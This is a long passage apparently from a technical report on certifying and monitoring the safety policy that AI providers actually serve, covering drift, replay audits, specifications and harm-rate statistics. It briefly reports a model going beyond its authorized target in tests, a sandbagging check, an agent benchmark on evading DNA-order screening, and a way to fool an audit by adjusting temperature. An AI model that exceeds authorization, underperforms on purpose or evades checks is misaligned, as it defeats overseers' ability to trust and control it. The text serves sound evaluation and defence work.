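Providers can change the weights, system prompt, filters or serving software behind a model name without changing the name. Some OpenAI responses include a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration behind the reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether this code could show which system had answered. Over two months, they sent one fixed prompt repeatedly to six model names and collected 69,600 fingerprints. The most stable name, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of replies. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints.

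A new code may not mean new behavior, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes cover. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log-probabilities of the first reply token. They found no suspected change at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated GPT-4o snapshot. The two studies cover different periods, but the contrast suggests that many fingerprint changes reflect infrastructure changes that have little effect on the output.

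Elsewhere, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. At that rate, an endpoint changes a little less than once a year. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one suspected change looked superficial, because the token text changed while the probabilities stayed the same.

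### Faults and differences between providers

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems overlapped. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, a misconfiguration corrupted output from three models, and a compiler bug disrupted token selection in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The corruption began on August 25. On September 12, Anthropic reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

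Karvonen and colleagues say one of these bugs prevented the server from sampling the most likely tokens. Such a bug could remove refusals, because the most likely first token after a harmful request often begins a refusal. However, these accounts concern output quality and include no refusal rates.

A second set of problems, in spring 2026, came from the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to write less. The API was unaffected, so a test through the API would have missed these problems. Anthropic's internal evaluations also did not reproduce them at first.

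The deployer's software can also cause errors. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, found that a client library had encoded audio twice, which made it unreadable to the model. The model still returned confident answers and estimated one 7-year-old's age at 48. With a newer version of the library, the estimate was 7, and neither version produced a warning. Evaluation software can distort results as much. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, recovered 85.9 points on a cybersecurity benchmark, mainly by letting a reasoning model continue past its first line break.

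Different companies can also serve the same open model differently. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues compared five providers' greedy replies from Llama 3.1 8B with those from a trusted copy. Groq's were close to the 16-bit original, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic's, Cerebras's and DeepInfra's diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The audit did not measure harm, but the distillation results above are a reason to retest refusals when the template changes.

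### Recompute replies to verify the model

The method behind that audit, called Token-DiFR, relies on how many servers sample. They add a random number g(v), multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and pick the highest total. This gives the softmax probabilities, but anyone who knows the random seed can reproduce the choice. Verification works as follows:

1. The provider generates a reply with a known seed.
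2. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position in one pass.
3. At each position, the verifier finds the token with the highest s(v) + T × g(v).
4. The verifier records how far the provider's token falls below that total, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with the range from honest runs.

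In the earlier example, "Sorry" has a score of 2 and "Sure" a score of 0. If the random numbers at T = 1 are 0.3 and 1.9, the totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so an honest server returns "Sorry". If a provider returned "Sure" instead, the gap at that position would be 0.4. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides ran the same model and settings.

About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. Detecting an 8-bit attention cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Smaller changes are harder to detect when the honest range includes several types of GPU. For one mixture-of-experts model, 10,000 tokens were not enough to reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

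The verifier needs the model's weights, so customers cannot use the method on a closed model, although its developer can. At temperatures above zero, the verifier also needs the seed and the provider's exact sampling code. Checking replies generated at temperature zero requires neither, but a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only at that setting and a different model at others.

Without seeds, the verifier can check the average log-probability of the returned tokens. This takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some faults, and a provider can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues hid 4-bit quantization from this check by lowering the temperature to 0.89, which restored the expected average. They did not test their method on speculative decoding.

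Other audits need no seeds or log-probabilities from the provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text and looks for replies that remain unlikely under the claimed model at any temperature. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints that served two open-weight models. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that used another model for 10% of requests. The test in Miao's *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) needs only 250 requests, but it can also reject an endpoint that runs the right model with different settings. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' system prompts cause similar false alarms, and avoids them by comparing which tools the model chooses.

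These audits test whether the model is the same, but a safety evaluator needs to know whether the policy has changed. A changed system prompt is a false alarm in a test of model identity but a real finding for a safety evaluator, so an audit that ignores prompts and temperatures is a poor safety monitor.

Providers could offer stronger evidence by running the model inside secure hardware that signs each reply along with a record of the weights and configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis favor this approach where providers cooperate, but note that commercial-scale AI services lack the infrastructure for it.

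### A monitoring routine

An hourly check can give early warning of a change if the API returns log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway did so. They average each token's log-probability over 24 hourly samples, do the same for the next 24, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They raise an alarm only when this difference is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A year of hourly requests costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

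This check misses changes in temperature or best-of-n selection, because it reads the probabilities before either step. It also compares neighboring periods, so a slow drift may never trigger it. A deployer therefore needs a second check that measures safety directly:

1. **Fix the prompts.** A set of 500 could combine direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests in the same style. Keeping them private makes it harder for anyone to tune a system to pass.
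2. **Set the baseline.** When the full safety evaluation passes, run the set ten times through the same product and client software that users have. If two runs disagree on 10% of harm labels, the harm rate in a single run has a standard deviation of about √(0.10 / (2 × 500)), or 1 point.
3. **Run it weekly.** Spread the requests over different hours and regions, since a fault may affect only some of them. Run the set again after any announced change to the model, system prompt, provider or client library.
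4. **Set the alarm at 3 points from the baseline.** With a standard deviation of 1 point, noise alone would trigger it about once in seven years, whereas a 2-point threshold would do so more than twice a year. A real shift of 3 points would trigger it in about half of the weekly runs, and at least once in four weeks 94% of the time. Detecting smaller shifts takes more prompts.
5. **Check the judge.** Relabel a stored set of old replies each week. If those labels change, the judge has changed.
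6. **Respond to an alarm.** Repeat the run the same day. If the shift persists, return to the last configuration that passed or restrict the service, and run the full paired comparison before restoring it.

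## Write down the policy that the evaluation certifies

A monitoring routine can detect a change only if somebody recorded what the safety test covered. That record is a policy specification, a written list of everything that determines the tested policy. A deployer can use it to tell whether a test result applies to the deployed system and which later changes require a new test.

A specification has to identify more than the weights, because a certificate that names only a checkpoint covers every variant that shares it, even if the variants behave differently. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested variants of OpenAI's model that had the same checkpoint but different safeguards. One benchmark consists of requests for an agent to evade the screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers turned off, the first variant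 refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, again with the classifiers off.

### Fields to record

In the table, the provider is whoever runs the model, and a third party is a supplier such as a cloud host. The last two rows describe the measurement rather than the policy.

| Field | What to record | Why | Who can change it |
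|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every file, parent checkpoint, later training | New training can weaken refusals | Provider, third party |
| Precision | Number format, quantizer and version, group size, calibration text, cache format | Builds of the same size can refuse at different rates | Provider, third party |
| Engine | Software version and settings, GPU type | Defaults and rounding affect replies | Provider, third party |
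| Prompt | Hashes of the chat template and system prompt, tools, client library | A new template can weaken refusals | Provider, sometimes the user |
| Sampling | Temperature, cutoffs and their order, penalties, reasoning effort | These control how often rare replies appear | Provider, often the user |
| Reply limit | Maximum tokens for reasoning and answer, stop sequences | A short limit can hide harm | Provider, often the user |
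| Draft model | Hash, acceptance rule, threshold | Under a lossy rule, the draft affects the reply | Provider |
| Selection | n, scorer hash, rule, tie-breaking | A scorer can favor harmful replies | Provider |
| Filters | Version, threshold, what the user gets after a block | Filters may supply most of the refusals | Provider, third party |
| Test | Source of prompts, samples per prompt, dates | Rates depend on the requests and the number of tries | Evaluator |
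| Judge | Model version, instructions, temperature, human checks | A new judge can change the rate by itself | Evaluator, third party |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, so a hash identifies weights far more reliably than a name does. A hash doesn't prove that the server loaded that file; proving that requires one of the audits described earlier.

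The weights field also needs to include the model's training history, because a single training stage can change behavior sharply. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) traces its model through twelve stages, from a numbered revision of NVIDIA's base model to a planned 8-bit copy. One stage, a round of reinforcement learning, raised the share of Indian-language reading questions that the model answered in English from 8.7% to 91.7%.

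Researchers often don't report which engine they used. *Inference for Reasoning Models* cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of papers that ran language models locally. Among the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. In the same survey, changing only the engine moved jailbreak success on identical weights by 8.9 percentage points.

The limit on reply length can matter even more. The same book tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics with a limit of 8 tokens and then 1,024, and accuracy rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. In thinking mode, a limit of 256 tokens left no room for an answer after the reasoning, so a safety test with that limit would have scored only the reasoning.

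Filters can also pass a request to a different model. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic updated its system card to describe a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model. The Opus model's policy determines the response to requests that trigger the safeguard, so the specification has to name that model too. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, already includes the reasoning mode, effort level and fallback setting in the name of the tested system on its results page, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

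Customers of a closed model can't calculate a hash, but they can record the exact model name, endpoint, client library and dates, and ask the provider to keep the rest on file. The dates matter because an endpoint can disappear during a study. OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026 while Stewart and colleagues were testing whether models could tell children from adults by their speech. The replacement refused all 924 attempts at each of the study's two yes-or-no age questions.

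The server should export as much of the record as possible, because people make mistakes when they write settings down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave one test a limit of a million tokens, and a correction six days later changed this to "an unlimited token budget". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 had a similar correction two days after publication, from "max effort" to "high effort".

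### State what the number means

The same replies can support very different claims. Stewart and colleagues asked a Gemini model whether each of 28 young children was over 13, repeating the question 27 times per child with various kinds of background noise. The model was wrong in 6.1% of its valid replies. It misjudged 67.9% of the children at least once, but it didn't misjudge any child most of the time. The 6.1% figure describes a typical reply, while 67.9% is closer to the risk that a child who keeps trying gets past an age check.

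A safety claim can take one of three forms:

- **Mean harm rate:** the rate for a typical single reply, which suits forecasts of total harm.
- **Any harmful reply in k:** the any-of-k rate, which suits services where users can retry.
- **Per-prompt worst case:** the highest probability of a harmful reply to any tested prompt. It suits requests for which one success would be a disaster.

The worst-case claim requires the most samples. Suppose each of 500 prompts gets 20 replies, and none of the 10,000 is harmful. The 95% upper limit on the harmful reply rate for the worst prompt is still 13.9%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 harmless replies to every prompt, or about 150,000 in total. Even then, the limit applies only to the prompts tested.

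The evaluator must also state how the claim counts replies that don't answer the question. On short recordings, GPT-4o's error rate for the over-13 question was 42.5% among valid answers. It was 14.7% if a product treated every non-answer as a "child" answer, and 80.1% if it treated every non-answer as an "adult" answer. A harm rate similarly depends on how the evaluator counts blocked requests, timeouts and incoherent text. Berriche and colleagues call this choice the denominator policy and list it among nine settings that an evaluation should fix.

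A one-sentence claim is complete if it specifies the policy, the source and dates of the requests, an upper bound on the rate of harmful replies, the confidence level of that bound, and the judge that decided which replies were harmful.

### Certify one setting or a range

A certificate can cover one setting, such as a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, or every setting that users or operators may choose, such as all temperatures from 0 to 1. The first kind, a point certificate, requires less testing and usually shows a lower harm rate. The second kind, a range certificate, lets an operator change settings within the range without a new test, but it must list the worst result in that range.

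Testing only the two ends of a temperature range can miss the worst setting. Suppose a model never starts to comply at T = 0 and writes only garbled text at T = 2. A test at both ends would find no usable harmful replies. At T = 1.3 the model starts to comply 2.8% of the time, and if 70% of those replies stay coherent, about 2.0% of all replies are harmful and usable.

An evaluator can choose test points as follows:

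1. Narrow the range first. Having the server reject temperatures above 1 costs less than testing them.
2. Test both ends, the default and at least one setting in between.
3. If users can change several settings, combine the extremes. Temperature, top-p and reasoning effort have eight such combinations.
4. Choose a margin in advance, and add a test point wherever neighboring results differ by more than that.
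5. Report the highest of the upper limits.

The last step needs no correction for multiple tests. The reported limit can be too low only if the limit for the tested setting that is truly worst is also too low, which happens at most 5% of the time.

A range certificate still depends on the rate not jumping between test points. A top-p cutoff can cause a jump, as in the earlier 1% example, but a top-k cutoff doesn't, because changing the temperature doesn't reorder the tokens.

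### A completed example

Fernway is an invented chat service for public libraries. It has three temperature settings, called precise (0.2), standard (0.7) and creative (1.0).

| Field | Fernway's entry |
|---|---|
| Specification | Version 12, hash 8d41… |
| Weights | 8-billion-parameter open chat model, hash 3f9c…, no further training |
| Precision | 4-bit AWQ, groups of 128, calibration text hash b27e…, 16-bit cache |
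| Engine | vLLM 0.11.0, container hash 77b0…, one type of GPU |
| Prompt | Template hash 10ce…, system prompt hash e5a8…, no tools |
| Sampling | T from 0.2 to 1.0, then top-p 0.95; no other cutoffs or penalties |
| Reply limit | 1,024 tokens, reasoning off |
| Draft model | Hash 92d3…, lossless rule |
| Selection | None (n = 1) |
| Filters | Output classifier hash c61f…, threshold 0.5, fixed refusal after a block |
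| Test | 600 harmful requests drawn at random from a private pool, half of them jailbreaks; 10 replies each at three temperatures; November 16–20, 2026 |
| Judge | Classifier hash 4ab9…, temperature zero; people read every flagged reply |

The evaluator sent the requests through the public website, so the filter was on. The upper limits are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

| Temperature | Mean harm rate | Upper limit | Any harmful reply in 10 |
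|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 7.0% |

At T = 1.0, 108 of the 6,000 replies (1.8%) were harmful, and they came from 42 of the 600 prompts. The harm rates of individual prompts had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. Dividing by √600 gives a standard error of 0.36 points, so the upper limit is 1.8 + 1.645 × 0.36, or 2.4%. Treating the 6,000 replies as independent would give a standard error of 0.17 points, which is too small because replies to the same prompt tend to get the same label.

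The judge may also have missed some harm. People read 600 randomly chosen unflagged replies from each run and found none harmful, so the judge could still have missed harm in up to 0.5% of replies. Adding this gives a limit of 2.9%. Confidence in the combined limit is at least 90% rather than 95%, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being too low.

Fernway can therefore say that, at each tested temperature, it gives a harmful reply to at most 2.9% of harmful requests like those in its pool. It cannot make a useful worst-case claim, because three prompts drew nine harmful replies out of ten at T = 1.0. It refused 15 of 400 harmless requests at T = 0.7, or 3.8% (95% interval 2.3% to 6.1%).

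The result covers single requests in English through the website, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 if the rate changes smoothly between the test points. It doesn't cover long conversations, other languages, attackers who adapt their prompts to Fernway, or users who try more than ten times.

| Change | Action |
|---|---|
| New weights, quantizer or calibration text | Full evaluation |
| New system prompt, template or filter | Paired comparison at all three temperatures |
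| New engine version, GPU type or client library | Paired comparison at T = 1.0 |
| Different temperature within the range | None |
| Temperature outside the range, or a new cutoff | Test the new extremes |
| New draft model with the lossless rule | Check that greedy text stays the same |
| Lossy rule or best-of-n selection | Full evaluation |
| New judge | Relabel the stored replies |
| New language, tools or longer conversations | Extend the test with matching prompts |

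The table also works for suppliers' changes if Fernway's contracts require suppliers to announce them. The monitoring routine covers unannounced changes.

### Capability tests need another policy

The main objection to testing the served policy is that the test can understate the danger. A developer who worries that a model could help someone build a weapon needs to know the most the model can do. Filters, refusals, short reply limits and low reasoning effort all hide some of that ability, so a test of dangerous capability should use the available settings that let the model do the most.

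The objection is correct for capability tests, but it doesn't apply to tests of what a system tends to do. SecureBio's report includes both kinds of test. A variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the DNA screening benchmark, while every variant with production safeguards refused all the requests. Neither result can replace the other, because the first shows how much help the model could give if its safeguards failed and the second shows how the served system responds to those requests.

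SecureBio also excludes refused questions from its knowledge scores. It explains that the scores measure performance on the questions the model answered, not how much help users can get. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have combined how much the model knows with how often it refuses. On a virology test, the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

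The strongest setting depends on who might misuse the model. A member of the public may be able to use only jailbreaks and retries. A customer with special access may have a version with fewer filters, and someone who steals the weights could remove refusals by fine-tuning. Each case needs its own specification. A capability limit measured on the original weights will usually hold for a quantized copy, since rounding rarely adds ability, but not for a copy with new tools or further training.

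Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes agent tests run "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The result measures the model's own tendency to refuse, which matters if a filter fails, but it isn't the refusal rate that users encounter. To evaluate covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used another policy, a "helpful-only variant" with reduced safety training, which is suitable for testing capability.

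To test systems "as deployed", Deniz and colleagues leave providers' content filters on, but they use standardized sampling settings. Their results are useful for comparing models, but a deployer with different settings can't treat them as a test of the deployed policy.

A report should therefore label each result as a capability or a tendency and name the policy behind it. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, does much of this in its summary of a test of Claude Opus 5.5. It states that it tested capabilities on five tasks, with API access over 10 business days, and did not try to assess the model's alignment. By contrast, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear from that sentence whether GPT-6 Astra also ran without safeguards, so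 the two rates may not be comparable.

### What developers publish now

Recent documents often describe the safeguards used in a test, but readers may still be unable to identify the whole policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model" with different safeguards. A result for Mythos 5.2 can therefore show what the shared model can do, but not how often Fable 5.2 refuses. Both products have an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. A customer who relies on a test of the standard mode should ask whether fast mode has the same output distribution.

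Tests may also cover more than one snapshot. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of a check for deliberate underperformance that used 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one. Mixing snapshots is a sensible way to look for a problem that might appear at any stage of training, but a rate measured on the mixture doesn't certify the final model.

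A published safeguard may also be temporary. The Opus 5.5 card describes "a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while Anthropic works to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. A later, looser filter could let more attacks through even if the weights stay the same, so the end of this period is a reason for a deployer to retest.

### Rules on modified models

Legal rules on modified models depend largely on computing power, which is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Quantization uses almost no compute, so it would fall far below this threshold even if it removed most of the model's refusals.

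The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A quantized or distilled copy would often meet it. Another is that the developer knows of no difference likely to increase the risk, but the developer might not know of any because it never tested the copy's refusals.

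California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 training operations. It also requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so it is unclear whether a 4-bit build would qualify. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, before later amendments, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, but many small distilled models cost far less than that.

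Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is closer to a specification. In its January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share the details of their evaluations and qualify their claims.

### Secrecy and frequent updates

Providers have good reasons not to publish every field, since a filter's exact threshold could help attackers and a scorer or quantization recipe may be a trade secret. A provider can instead show the full specification to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish its hash. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents outsiders from checking guesses about its contents. The provider can't alter the document without changing the hash, so the auditor can confirm which policy the certificate covered. The form of the claim, the dates, the judge and the settings that users can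 change reveal little and should still be public.

Frequent updates are a harder problem. OpenAI published four safety documents for several different models in 75 days: a system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026; *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26; and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Pre-release testing has to fit the same pace. SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 6 and delivered its final report a week later, four days before the release.

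Human reading is the largest cost of a test like Fernway's. Generating the 18,400 replies in its evaluation would cost about $370, at 500 tokens each and Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, and much less with a small open model. Reading the 234 flagged replies and 1,800 unflagged ones at a minute each would take 34 hours.

A provider can save most of that time by recording each update as a list of changed fields and testing only what those fields could affect. After a change of engine, for example, it can reuse the stored replies from the last approved version in a paired comparison. People would then read the replies whose labels changed and a small random sample of the rest. Since small shifts can add up over many updates, the provider should compare each version with both the previous version and the last fully tested one.
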